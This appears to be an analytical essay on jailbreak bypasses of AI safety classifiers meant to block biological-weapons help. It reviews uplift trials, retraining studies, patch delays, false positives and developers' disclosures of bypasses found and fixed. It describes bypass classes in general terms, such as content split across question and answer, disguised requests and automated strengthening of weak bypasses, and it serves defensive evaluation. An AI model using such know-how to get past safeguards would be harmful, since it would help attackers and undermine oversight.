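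The helpful-only group scored significantly higher than the other two groups. The safeguarded group scored about the same as the control group, with no statistically significant difference. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had considerably damaged the model's abilities, but cautioned against assuming that every bypass does so.

The lack of a difference between the safeguarded and control groups is weak evidence, because each group had only eight people. A standard comparison of two groups this small has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.5 standard deviations, which means the average member of the better group would outscore about 93 per cent of the other group. It would miss a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually call large, about two times in three. The bypass could therefore have given novices a substantial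 advantage over internet search without the trial detecting it.

The gap between the safeguarded and helpful-only groups is more convincing because it was large enough to show up even with so few people, though small trials that find a difference tend to exaggerate its size. Technical problems delayed access to the models and the bypass tool, so Anthropic gave the safeguarded group three days instead of two. The extra day should have helped that group, which makes its poor result more striking, but the disruption may have hurt its performance. Anthropic confirmed that participants could get relevant answers through the tool, and it helped anyone who reported errors.

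The larger limitation is that the trial tested only one bypass. If some of AISI's bypasses keep nearly all of a model's accuracy, novices given one of those might do about as well as the helpful-only group. A better trial would give different groups bypasses of different quality and check whether the rubric scores, which developers now use as a substitute for this kind of trial, predict the novices' results.

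Sixteen hours is also short compared with the weeks or months in Anthropic's threat model. A novice with more time might learn to spot the gaps in a degraded answer and ask again, or might follow a wrong answer for longer. The trial cannot show which is more likely.

### Rubric scores from the 2025 challenge

Anthropic's public challenge provides a second estimate of how much a bypass degrades answers, although its eight questions were about chemical weapons. For each question, Anthropic published the average rubric score of the answers that passed, the pass mark, and the average score of a helpful-only model. The last column here gives the passing answers' average as a percentage of the helpful-only model's.

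| Question | Passing bypass answers | Pass mark | Helpful-only model | Bypass as share of helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 4 | 6.8 | 62% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 4 | 4.4 | 109% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3 | 4.6 | 70% |
| 4 | 6.2 | 6 | 8.25 | 75% |
| 5 | 5.1 | 5 | 8.6 | 59% |
| 6 | 6.0 | 4 | 9.6 | 63% |
| 7 | 4.2 | 4 | 6.5 | 65% |
| 8 | 5.0 | 5 | 7.2 | 69% |
| Average | 4.8 | 4.4 | 7.0 | 69% |

On average, the bypass answers had about 69 per cent of the detail of the helpful-only answers. The scores do not show that a bypass makes the model nearly a third less useful to an attacker.

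The main problem is that participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, which Anthropic acknowledges probably explains much of the gap. The scores fit this explanation, since on six of the eight questions the average was no more than 0.2 points above the pass mark. On question 2, where the bypass answers scored higher than the helpful-only model's, the pass mark was 91 per cent of the helpful-only score, so an answer had to be nearly as detailed to pass.

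The averages are also biased in the other direction, because they leave out every answer that failed. The 69 per cent therefore overstates what an ordinary attempt produced, even though it understates the best answer that a bypass could produce with more work. A tester could separate the two effects by applying a finished bypass many times to each question and scoring every answer, including refusals and failures.

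### From a written protocol to the laboratory

Other studies have measured how much AI helps novices without testing a bypass, and they indicate what is at stake if a classifier fails. AISI asked people without specialist training to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for a virology procedure. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet. AISI scores feasibility on a ten-point scale, where a score below 5 means the protocol lacks something essential. It also had a selection of protocols tested in a laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful.

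Odds are easy to misread as probabilities. If p is the chance of success, then

odds = p / (1 − p)

If 10 per cent of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, their odds of success would be 0.11. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives 0.52, or a success rate of about 34 per cent with AI. If half of the internet group had succeeded, the rate with AI would be about 82 per cent. In both cases the chance of success rises by a factor of less than 4.7, but the gain is still large.

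Laboratory work is a harder test, because a person can have good instructions and still carry them out badly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to virology. Some had AI models and the internet, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

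Only roughly four or five people in each group finished, so the main result was unlikely to reveal a moderate benefit even if there was one. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference or even lowered the chance of success. The trial gives good reason to doubt that mid-2025 models could turn many novices into competent laboratory workers within weeks. It is much weaker evidence against a modest benefit, and it leaves open what newer models can do.

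AISI is more positive about practical help, reporting that novices with an AI model can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. The published account does not compare these novices with a group that lacked AI, so it does not measure uplift. The novices who consulted the model more may also have been more careful or better motivated.

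The association with frequent use is still relevant to the theory behind fast patching, which assumes that a novice needs help throughout a project. AISI's work on images is relevant too. AISI asked models to diagnose laboratory problems from photographs, using the sort of questions a novice would ask, and in mid-2025 a model outperformed human experts for the first time. A novice can photograph a problem only after it happens, so this kind of help requires access to a model during the work. But a novice could also take such problems to a different model, including an open-weight one, since a question about a failed experiment often looks ordinary.

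The difference between AISI's protocol result and the result of the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that AI helps novices more with writing than with practical work. Anthropic graded written plans in its 24-person trial, so the helpful-only group's advantage may overstate what an unguarded model would add to a real attempt.

### Scoring AI skill and subject skill separately

A single number such as 7 hours combines several things that an attacker may or may not have. Anthropic separates some of them in its draft severity scale for cyber bypasses of Claude Fable 5. The scale scores a bypass on four properties:

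1. Capability gain is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
2. Breadth is how many different tasks it works on.
3. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and AI skill a person needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

Capability gain concerns skill in the subject, since the highest score goes to a bypass that produces expert-level work or significantly speeds up experts. Ease of weaponization concerns skill with AI models. Anthropic notes that a bypass can score high on one and low on the other. It adds these two scores to two others to set a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the bypass is assigned level 0. Anthropic can raise the calculated level, for example when no fix will be available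 soon, but can't lower it.

Separating the two skills is just as useful in biology. The bypass in the 24-person trial came with a tool that made it very easy to use, but it appeared to give novices little extra ability. AISI's bypass of the later system was hard to find, but the answers it produced may have been close to those of an unguarded model. Some attackers also have only one of the skills, such as the trained scientists who hid their purpose from Claude in cases that Anthropic disclosed.

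The scoring of capability gain would need to change for biology. In computer security, Anthropic gives less weight to a bypass that helps only novices. In biology, ASL-3 and CB-1 focus on help for novices, so a bypass that raised a beginner to the level of a competent graduate could be extremely serious even if it taught an expert nothing. One solution would be to score the gain twice, once for novices and once for expert teams.

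Accuracy should also count for more in biology than in cyber. The cyber scale already lowers the score if an expert has to sort good outputs from bad ones, even though an attacker can often run code and see within minutes whether it works. A biological procedure may take weeks to fail, and a novice may not learn why.

The third property does not transfer directly either. Turning a cyber bypass into an attack happens mostly on a computer, and the model can do much of the work. In biology, an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and the draft scale does not score these. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that many novices fail at this practical stage. A biological scale could score these practical obstacles separately, or assume they are the same for every bypass and compare only the help each bypass provides.

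Another difficulty is that the scale compares a bypass with the other tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a bypass that leads a model to find a notorious software flaw. The bypass would have been severe in 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. This moving baseline works well in computer security, where defenders use the same tools to find and repair flaws, but biology has no equivalent repair. If an open-weight model began to give novices dangerous help, bypasses of every comparable guarded model would start to score zero, even though the danger to the public would have increased. A fixed baseline, like the 2023 tools that Anthropic uses for ASL-3, avoids this problem.

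Finally, a small trial could distort the score. An evaluator who read the lack of a significant difference between the safeguarded and control groups as zero capability gain would assign level 0 to a bypass that may have given real help. To avoid this, an evaluator using such a scale in biology would need to score the upper end of the plausible range or run trials with many more than eight people in each group.

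## Experiments on retraining classifiers after a bypass

Once a developer decides that a bypass is serious enough to fix, it has to teach the classifier to recognise it. The developer often has only a handful of examples, and a classifier trained on so few may learn their exact wording and little else. Researchers therefore have a language model write variants of the bypass, a technique called jailbreak proliferation. It works like this:

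1. The developer collects one or more prompts that got through.
2. A language model summarises the approach they share and writes many new prompts that apply it to other harmful requests.
3. The developer retrains the classifier on the original prompts, the variants and a large number of harmless prompts.
4. The developer tests the new classifier on attacks that it kept out of the training data, and on harmless prompts to see whether false positives have risen.

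### The 2024 study

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) introduced the technique in *Rapid Response*. They noted that people had publicly broken even the best static defences within hours of release, and proposed that developers learn to block whole groups of attacks after seeing a few examples.

To test this, they used an open classifier, Llama Guard 2, to check the prompts sent to three chat models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. They ran each of six known attack strategies on 100 harmful requests to produce training examples. One test set used the same strategies on different requests. Another used altered versions of the strategies on further requests, to simulate attackers who adapt an old bypass to a new defence. Another language model made 1,000 attempts per strategy to write these variants.

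The researchers compared five ways of using the examples and variants:

- Fine-tuning retrains the classifier on them, together with an equal number of harmless prompts.
- Few-shot prompting leaves the classifier as it is, but shows it the five most similar known attacks each time it judges a prompt.
- Pattern matching has a language model write text patterns that block any prompt they fit.
- The embedding method converts each prompt into a list of numbers and trains a simple statistical classifier on those.
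- The defence prompt is a short reminder, written by a language model, that the system adds to the user's prompt.

Fine-tuning worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6 per cent (a factor of more than 240) on those strategies and by 93.6 per cent (a factor of more than 15) on altered versions of them. Pattern matching cut the rate by a factor of more than 15 on the familiar strategies from one example, but its effectiveness fell much more on the altered versions.

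Fine-tuning worked mostly because of the variants. When the researchers trained the classifier on repeated copies of the single example, the attacks' average success rate across both test sets was 12 per cent. When they used the full set of variants, it fell to about 1.3 per cent. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, though less consistently.

These are large effects, but the attackers in the study could not respond to the patch. Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions in advance, and they acknowledge that people who know how a developer patches its classifiers might design attacks to evade that method. The harmful requests covered general misconduct rather than biology specifically. The study also assumes that the developer can detect a successful bypass after it happens.

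### Anthropic's test on later attacks

Anthropic reported a more demanding test in May 2025. It split about 16,000 prompts from the 2024 red-teaming campaign into two halves by date, trained a classifier on variants of the earlier half, and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. On roughly 8,000 prompts, that would be a drop from about 880 successful attacks to about 42.

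Splitting by date is better than splitting at random because a real developer has only past attacks to learn from. But both halves came from the same people working on the same ten questions. A participant who found a promising method early could keep using it, so the later half probably contains many attacks that closely resemble earlier ones. Anthropic also had thousands of prompts to learn from, whereas a developer that has just received its first report of a bypass may have only one.

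The starting figure of 11 per cent is surprisingly high. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from the same campaign, about 14 per cent succeeded against the model with only its refusal training, and 0.5 per cent succeeded against the prototype's full set of classifiers. So unless the grading differed, the system that Anthropic patched was barely better than one with no classifier. The result may show that a few hours' work can make a weak classifier about as good as the prototype, but it is weaker evidence that the same work would much improve a classifier that already blocks 99.5 per cent of such prompts.

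The largest gap is that nobody wrote new attacks against the patched classifier. Every prompt in the later half was an attempt to get past the old system. A red-teamer facing the new one would notice that the old methods had stopped working and try others, and the 0.53 per cent figure doesn't measure how long it would take to find one that works. To find out, a developer could give one group of red-teamers the patched classifier and a similar group the unpatched one, then compare the hours each group needs to find a universal bypass.

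Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, used an automated attacker to find failures in a small language model and its reward model, which scores answers during training, and then repaired those failures. There was no separate classifier. The attacker concentrated on whatever had worked before. After the repair, the language model did substantially better on several adversarial safety tests, with no loss of general ability and about the same rate of false refusals. But those tests used existing sets of prompts, so they don't show how long the repair would hold against an attacker who adapts to it.

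### Which step is slow

Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to create a new classifier and 1 to 2 hours to evaluate it. Deployment could add further delays, in some cases of days. Suppose that retraining takes 40 minutes, evaluation 2 hours and deployment two days:

0.67 + 2 + 48 = 50.67 hours

Retraining then accounts for about 1.3 per cent of the total time. Halving the retraining time would save 20 minutes, while cutting deployment from two days to one would save 24 hours.

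A commercial system has a similar bottleneck. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how the security company Sangfor, where some of them work, automated updates to its live classifier for business chatbots. A typical update takes 16 hours. Staff spend about 2 hours confirming the problem and preparing examples, language models take 5 hours to write some 4,000 more and 3 hours to check them, and training takes 6 hours. Some updates need 8 more hours of corrective training. The same work used to take Sangfor's staff 40 to 90 hours.

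Those 16 hours exclude release review. Ming and colleagues report that the pace now depends on how quickly new threats appear and updates pass that review. The system dealt with 14 of the 15 new threats between April and June 2026. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over. The figures come from the company itself, and they may not carry over to the long conversations that a biological classifier has to judge, because the system handles only single requests and single exchanges.

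The remaining delay is therefore mostly organisational. A developer can shorten it by deciding in advance who may approve an emergency patch and which tests it must pass. Skipping the tests would be a poor way to save time, because a hurried patch can block a lot of legitimate work.

### What a patch costs harmless users

In Anthropic's test, the false positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose by about a fifth, from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. Anthropic thinks the classifier had probably begun to block more general biology.

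If each patch added 3.6 percentage points and nothing reversed the effect, ten patches would raise the share of these questions that the classifier blocks to 53.9 per cent. This illustration is pessimistic, since the patch in the test drew on thousands of attacks and a normal one would be narrower. But the increases can still add up, so a developer has to track their total as well as the increase from each patch.

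The usual check, which measures refusals on ordinary conversations, can easily miss an increase in refusals on advanced biology. Peng and colleagues set the threshold of their fine-tuned classifier to keep refusals roughly constant, and found only a minimal increase on the ordinary conversations in WildChat. But few ordinary conversations concern advanced biology. If one in a thousand did, a rise of 3.6 points among them would add only 0.0036 points to the overall refusal rate, so a biologist would notice the change long before it showed up in the average.

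Anthropic believes it could probably undo the increase by generating more examples of harmless advanced biology. Sangfor's results give this some support. One update raised the share of harmful gambling requests that its classifier caught from 42.6 to 98.9 per cent, and reduced the share of harmless ones that it blocked from 17.8 to 1.5 per cent. The new training data included harmless requests about gambling, so the classifier could not succeed by blocking every mention of the topic. When the researchers trained only on examples that the old classifier had misclassified or scored with low confidence, the retrained one blocked 8.8 per cent of harmless requests.

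A patch can reduce false positives if the developer has good examples of harmless questions that closely resemble dangerous ones. These are harder to produce in biology than in gambling, because telling a harmless virology question from a dangerous one takes expertise, and some questions have both harmless and dangerous uses.

### Variants and weaknesses

A developer can patch one variant of a bypass by blocking it, or patch the underlying weakness by removing whatever allowed that variant to work.

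Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, give a mathematical account of how much the difference matters. Suppose there are N possible attacks, and each round of testing has at least a probability ε of finding any given attack that still works. If the developer repairs everything it finds and never loses an earlier repair, the chance that some attack still works after t rounds is

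P(not finished after t rounds) ≤ N(1 − ε)^t

To be at least 1 − δ sure of having blocked every attack, it is enough to run

t ≥ ln(N/δ) / ε

rounds. As an illustration, take 1,000 attacks and a test that finds one of them at random each round, so that ε is 0.001. If each repair blocks only the attack that the test found, the formula gives 9,904 rounds for 95 per cent confidence. Now suppose the attacks fall into ten families of 100, and each repair blocks a whole family. There are then only ten things to find, each with a probability of 0.1 per round, and 53 rounds are enough.

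Retraining on variants of one bypass is meant to teach the classifier to block related attacks too. The results on altered attacks suggest that this often works, but a language model asked to imitate an example will mostly produce attacks that resemble it. If attackers can exploit the same weakness in ways that look quite different, developers may need another remedy, such as the exchange classifier that Anthropic introduced when testers learned to split harmful content between question and answer.

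The number of possible attacks can also grow, because longer conversations and new tools make new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan show that, as the number grows, a developer can eventually block each attack and still be open to some attack at every moment. In their numerical experiments, faster repair could shorten a compromise without making one less likely.

In software security, a patch that stops the reported attack can leave the underlying flaw exploitable. In *P2Patch* (2026), one AI agent repairs a flaw in a program and another looks for a new way to exploit the same flaw. The second agent found one in 41 per cent of runs after the patch had blocked the original attack. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), the attacking agent won 115 of the 117 rounds where the defender had changed the code. Those rounds were not independent, since the same agents carried on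 from one to the next. In at least one round the attacker also read the patch, whereas someone attacking Claude sees only whether the system blocks a prompt. These rates are therefore a poor guide to how often retrained classifiers would fail, but they show that blocking the original attack is weak evidence that a flaw has been fixed.

### Protection against other attacks, and forgetting

Anthropic expects each fix to make later bypasses harder to find, based on the 2025 chemical-weapons test with held-out attacks. That test shows that broad initial training protects against unfamiliar attacks, but it does not measure how much a single patch adds. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues trained a model itself to resist successful red-team attacks, but the protection did not reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

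Sangfor's record allows a more direct check because Ming and colleagues added one threat to the classifier's training at each update and tested every version on six threats. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which fall when a classifier misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones.

| Threat, in order of update | At the start | Just before its own update | Just after | After all six updates |
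|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass technique A | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Territorial misinformation | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Physical-harm misinformation | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Bypass technique B | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Bypass technique C | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

For the five threats patched later, the earlier patches for other threats added an average of 6.7 points, and their own patches then added an average of 36.3 points. If biological classifiers behave similarly, fixing one bypass would make others somewhat harder to use, but a developer could not rely on that fix to close a bypass the developer had never seen.

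One alternative is to look for new bypasses before anybody reports them. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a classifier that trains continuously against an automated attacker, which keeps developing new attacks. The classifier caught an average of 95.0 per cent of unsafe content on nine standard tests. These tests do not adapt to the classifier, and the figure does not account for false positives.

The last column of the table concerns catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses part of what it learned before when it learns something new. Patching a classifier against a new bypass might therefore reopen an old one. One common remedy is replay, which mixes old training examples with the new ones. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), which studies language models rather than classifiers, notes that researchers have paid less attention to whether such remedies preserve safety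 than to whether they preserve ordinary skills.

The available results for classifiers are reassuring. Sangfor trains each new version from scratch on the examples it has kept from every earlier update, and no threat's score in the table fell by more than about half a point after the update for that threat. Scores on six general safety tests also held up, although one fell from 77.0 to 73.8 by the fourth update before recovering. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) instead updated only a small part of a very small classifier as new types of attack arrived. The classifier needed a median of two training steps to reach its best performance on each type, and its F1 score on familiar prompts stayed around 85, varying by 0.4 points either way.

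Both sequences were short, and a biological classifier may go through many more patches over several years. Small losses could then accumulate without any single update failing its checks. Sangfor's rule, for instance, lets an update go live if the score on each earlier threat has dropped by no more than 5 points since the previous version. Over five further updates, the score on one threat could fall by 25 points while every update passes. A developer can prevent this by also requiring every later version to meet a fixed minimum score on each old bypass.

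## What developers report about bypasses found and fixed in deployed systems

In an experiment, researchers already have the bypass and can test a new classifier as soon as they have trained it. A developer with a live system first has to find out about the bypass, and later has to get the fix to every customer. Anthropic has published a plan for doing this and a partial account of how the plan worked.

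### The plan and its two speeds

Anthropic wrote its plan for fixing bypasses in October 2024, seven months before it switched on its biological classifiers. The plan appears on the page that logs changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules that tie the company's safeguards to its models' abilities (Anthropic, 2026). The company expected to find new bypasses through offline monitoring or its bug bounty. It would then retrain the classifiers, validate them and test them against the new pattern. If it could not patch a bypass immediately, it would change the model's instructions to reinforce the safety rules, and people would review the difficult cases. The plan was non-binding and set no deadlines.

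In May 2025, Anthropic said that adjusting the classifiers often takes 1 to 10 days, while developing a new kind of defence takes weeks to months. It did not say how many repairs these figures were based on, but there can't have been many to the live system, because the classifiers had only just been deployed. By then, the bug bounty and other red-teaming had found a small number of potentially effective bypasses. Anthropic said effective fixes were "available" for all of them, which does not necessarily mean it had deployed them.

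Anthropic also said that if public bypasses became too common or too hard to patch, it might add layers such as probes or pattern-matching filters, run larger classifiers, or pay more for reports. It gave these as examples and did not commit to any of them. It had adopted probes by January 2026 and raised its maximum bounty by February. But probes also cut costs, so these changes are poor evidence that ordinary patching had failed.

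The policy at the time required Anthropic to state in advance what evidence would show that its safeguards were keeping risk within the accepted range. The closest thing to such a figure is the estimate that a highly effective public bypass would be live on no more than 1 day in every 5 to 10. The estimate is useful because later events could contradict it.

### What Anthropic disclosed in February 2026

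Nine months later, Anthropic compared the estimate with its experience in its first Risk Report. The table lists what it made public.

| Question | Public answer in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publicly known universal bypasses | None known since May 2025 |
| Universal bypasses in private online spaces | None found, though the searchers may not have reached the right places |
| Bypasses found by the bug bounty and outside red-teamers | Some, including a limited number of universal ones, with no exact count |
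| How many of these Anthropic had fixed | All but the most recent, which it was still working on |
| How long the fixes took | "longer to remediate than we had hoped" |
| How long each bypass worked before its discovery | No figure |
| Effect on the model's answers | Most bypasses seem to make them worse, on limited testing |

The admission about slow fixes is the most informative entry, and it is credible because it reflects badly on the company. But it does not include how long the fixes took. The February document repeats the four considerations that determine how fast Anthropic responds, such as whether a bypass is public, but leaves out the two speeds from 2025. If the company had still hoped for 1 to 10 days, some fixes presumably took longer than ten, which could mean two weeks or four months.

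Anthropic removed some details for public safety, including some from its passages on the bug bounty and on how much bypasses degrade the model's answers. The unredacted version may therefore contain some of the missing numbers. Withholding a description of a working bypass is easy to justify, but disclosing that the company had fixed, say, six bypasses in a median of 20 days seems unlikely to help an attacker.

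Anthropic's claims that bypasses degrade the model's answers also became weaker over the nine months. In May 2025, it wrote that intensive red-teaming had found very few highly effective universal bypasses, and that all of them had appeared to reduce the model's abilities. In February 2026, it made a similar claim about most of the bypasses it had learned of, so some may have reduced the model's abilities little or not at all. The two claims may cover different sets of bypasses. In the February text, Anthropic wrote that abilities were reduced "sometimes substantially" in one passage and "often very significantly" in another, which makes it hard to judge how much a typical bypass would help a novice.

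A month before the Risk Report, Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reported that no universal bypass of the newest system had yet been found. This is consistent with a bypass remaining unfixed in February if that bypass was not universal or affected an older system. The Risk Report indicates that red-teaming had found a limited number of universal bypasses, but does not specify whether the unfixed bypass was one of them.

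### Where the delay could have arisen

Anthropic can monitor bounty participants' attempts and train on them. It should therefore be able to learn of a bypass they find almost as soon as it works. On average, more than 100 participants had been active each month since May 2025.

The delays were therefore probably in the later stages. Retraining and automated evaluation take only hours, so they are unlikely to explain a delay of weeks. Triage and rollout are more likely causes, as is designing a new defence if the bypass exposed a weakness that more training examples could not fix.

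Anthropic's testing rules may add to the delay. Before it deploys a significant change to its classifiers, it generally runs a dedicated bug bounty on the new system. This is sensible, because a hurried redesign could fix the old weakness but introduce a new one. But people need time to join the bounty and test the system properly, and the old system stays in use until they finish. A company that reported only how fast it made repairs would have a reason to skip the bounty.

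### Comparing the record with the estimate

Anthropic's estimate was about public bypasses, and by February the company knew of none. In the earlier illustration, where each bypass stays live for five days, users would be exposed to one on 10 per cent of days if a new public bypass appeared every 47 days on average. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in nine months (about 270 days) is roughly 0.3 per cent, so public bypasses were almost certainly rarer than that.

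How rare they were is less certain, because a quiet period can be partly luck. If bypasses appear at random at a constant rate, a record of none in 270 days is consistent, at the 95 per cent level, with a rate as high as one every 90 days. The highest share of exposed days that fits the record is then

share = 1 − exp( −D / 90 )

where D is the average number of days that a public bypass would stay live.

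| Average time live (D) | Highest share of days that fits the record |
|---|---|
| 5 days | 5% |
| 10 days | 11% |
| 20 days | 20% |
| 30 days | 28% |
| 60 days | 49% |

These are upper limits, and the true shares could be much lower. The estimate depends on patching speed even when no public bypass has appeared. The record supports it well if Anthropic would fix a bypass within ten days, but if a fix would take a month, nine months without a public bypass is too short a period to rule out a share above 20 per cent.

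The privately reported bypasses are the only evidence of how fast Anthropic repairs its live system, and those repairs took longer than the company had hoped. It would probably fix a public bypass faster, since public availability is the first consideration on its list. Its draft severity scale for computer security also gives a bypass no points for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and full points if it is already public. The slow repairs of confidentially reported bypasses may therefore reflect deliberate priorities. But up to February 2026, Anthropic knew of no public universal bypass of these classifiers, so its speed in repairing one, which matters most to its argument, was untested.

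### Why slow repairs of private bypasses still matter

A bypass that only a bounty hunter and the developer know about gives no help to an attacker. The danger is that somebody else finds the same weakness before the developer closes it. If the chance of this is h per day, the chance that it happens within D days is

chance = 1 − exp( −hD )

Suppose the daily chance that someone else finds a bypass, h, is 0.5 per cent. The chance that someone finds it before the developer fixes it is then about 2.5 per cent if the fix takes 5 days, 14 per cent if it takes 30 and 36 per cent if it takes 90. Nobody has published an estimate of h for biological classifiers. It is probably higher for simple bypasses than for ones that took an expert weeks to find, which is a reason to fix the simple ones first.

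Slow repairs also leave more bypasses open at once. If the bounty produces one bypass every 20 days, a developer that takes 5 days to fix each will have an average of 0.25 open at any time, while one that takes 60 days will have three. A longer backlog creates more combinations of unfixed bypasses, and under the draft severity scale Anthropic can raise a bypass's rating if it combines with others into something materially worse.

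### What counts as fixed

In its discussion of repairs, Anthropic does not define when a bypass counts as remediated. The term could mean that the classifier now blocks the exact prompts reported, that it blocks many variants of them, or that the person who found the bypass tried again and failed. The retraining experiments suggest that these standards can differ a good deal, since a patch usually works better on familiar attacks than on altered ones. A developer that uses the first standard will report faster repairs than one that uses the last, but its users will be less safe.

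A fix also has to reach every platform that offers the model. Customers can use Claude through Anthropic directly or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic regularly sends identical batches of prompts to all three and checks that each blocks the same content, which is a good way to catch a platform that missed an update. If a fix reached one platform on the second day and another on the ninth, the exposure window would last nine days, though the developer could truthfully say that it had deployed a fix in two.

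Such a check covers only the routes the company thinks to include. According to The Next Web, Anthropic later wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The classifiers had been off on those platforms for eleven months.

### What government testers found

Much of the most skilled testing comes from two government bodies, AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) outlines what they found in several versions of the classifiers, including those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and how the company responded.

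| Finding | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| A way to make early classifiers miss content entirely | Patched the weaknesses |
| A sophisticated universal bypass that standard detection missed | Restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness |
| Disguised requests that the classifiers failed to recognise | Improved detection of disguised content |
| Universal bypasses designed around Anthropic's particular defences | Made targeted improvements to the filters |
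| An automated system that developed a weaker bypass into an effective universal one | Was using the result to improve the safeguards in September 2025 |

These responses fit the two speeds in the May 2025 plan. Most sound like adjustments to existing classifiers, while the restructuring is among the changes that take weeks to months. But Anthropic gives no dates, so neither time range can be confirmed from its account. The company uses the word "patched" only for the first finding. The last finding was recent, and Anthropic did not claim to have fixed it.

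The restructuring is the most encouraging entry in the table. Anthropic chose this slower repair because other attacks could have exploited the same weakness. Training the classifier to recognise that one bypass would have been quicker, and easier to report as a success. The restructuring would score worse if repairs were measured only by speed.

The testers found some of the weaknesses in prototypes and others in live systems. When Anthropic fixed a bypass before release, attackers never had a chance to use it, but a bypass in a live system may have worked for weeks or months before the testers found it. Anthropic does not separate its findings into these two groups, although the difference matters more to public safety than the number of findings.

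Anthropic gave the testers far more help than an attacker would have. They could use versions of the model with every level of protection, including none, which let them develop an attack in stages. They received descriptions of the safeguards, lists of known weaknesses and details of what the classifiers prohibit, and they could see the classifiers' scores. An outsider without these advantages might be unable to find some of the same bypasses. At the busiest times, the testers were also in daily contact with Anthropic's engineers, which removed most of the delay between discovery and triage.

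### The August 2026 report

In February, Anthropic promised to return to repair times in its next Risk Report. The Next Web reports that the company published the report on 14 August, covering events up to 15 July. The blogger thezvi (2026) reviewed it at length in *Anthropic Risk Report* and found that its discussion of classifiers mostly repeated earlier reports. Neither account gives a repair time for any classifier bypass.

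The Next Web gives a repair time for another kind of fault. For several weeks, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get access to models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview without its blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of the flaw from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes and closed it the same day. If "several weeks" means three, those 90 minutes were about 0.3 per cent of the time that the flaw was open, so earlier detection could have reduced the exposure far more than a faster response. Access faults are much easier to close than weaknesses in a classifier, so the 90 minutes should not be taken as typical of bypasses.

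The reviewer observes that AISI seems to be much better at finding new bypasses of the classifiers than all of Anthropic's other channels, which include a bounty with over 100 active participants a month. If one government team finds more than those channels do, a month with few bounty reports is weak evidence that the system is secure. As thezvi also argues, AISI is unlikely to be near the limit of what a skilled team could find.

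Anthropic aims to make its internal red team better at finding potential bypasses than all the bounty participants combined. This would be progress, because an internal team can report a bypass without negotiating over payment or confidentiality. But AISI apparently exceeds that standard already, so a team that met it could still miss bypasses that another group of experts would find.

The August report also raised Anthropic's February rating of the risk from its models in this area, from very low but not negligible to low. Anthropic made the change after discovering that the classifiers had been off for some of its traffic at the time of the first rating. The company added that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed. It deserves credit for correcting itself in public. The February assessment was sincere and detailed, but it was incomplete, and no outsider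 was in a position to notice.

Outside review would help. Since April 2026, the Responsible Scaling Policy has allowed Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic must brief regularly, to request an external review of a Risk Report. According to The Next Web, the Trust had not requested one by August. Anthropic did give Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and have it review a draft, but a developer's own model is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer. The model's review called the section it covered candid, but criticised Anthropic for entirely removing an incident, concerning model behaviour rather than biology, that could have been described abstractly.

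### Bypasses that nobody counts

Developers can report only the bypasses they have detected, so a rise in the reported number may mean that the classifiers have become weaker or that the developer has become better at finding bypasses. Suppose ten bypasses exist in one year and the developer detects three. If six exist the next year and the developer detects five, the reported number rises from three to five while the number of undetected bypasses falls from seven to one.

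Ecologists who cannot count every animal in a population solve a similar problem by sampling it twice and checking how many animals appear in both samples. The same method could be applied to bypasses if two groups searched independently. If one group finds n₁ bypasses, the other finds n₂ and they have m in common, a rough estimate of the total is

N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m

For example, if the bounty finds 5 bypasses, AISI finds 12 and 3 are the same, the estimated total is 20. Together they have found 14 different bypasses, so about 6 remain. The estimate is likely to be too low, because both searches find the easiest bypasses and miss the hardest. Someone must also decide when two bypasses are the same, which is difficult if many exploit overlapping weaknesses. Still, Anthropic presumably has the data for this calculation, and could publish only the overlap without revealing how any bypass works.

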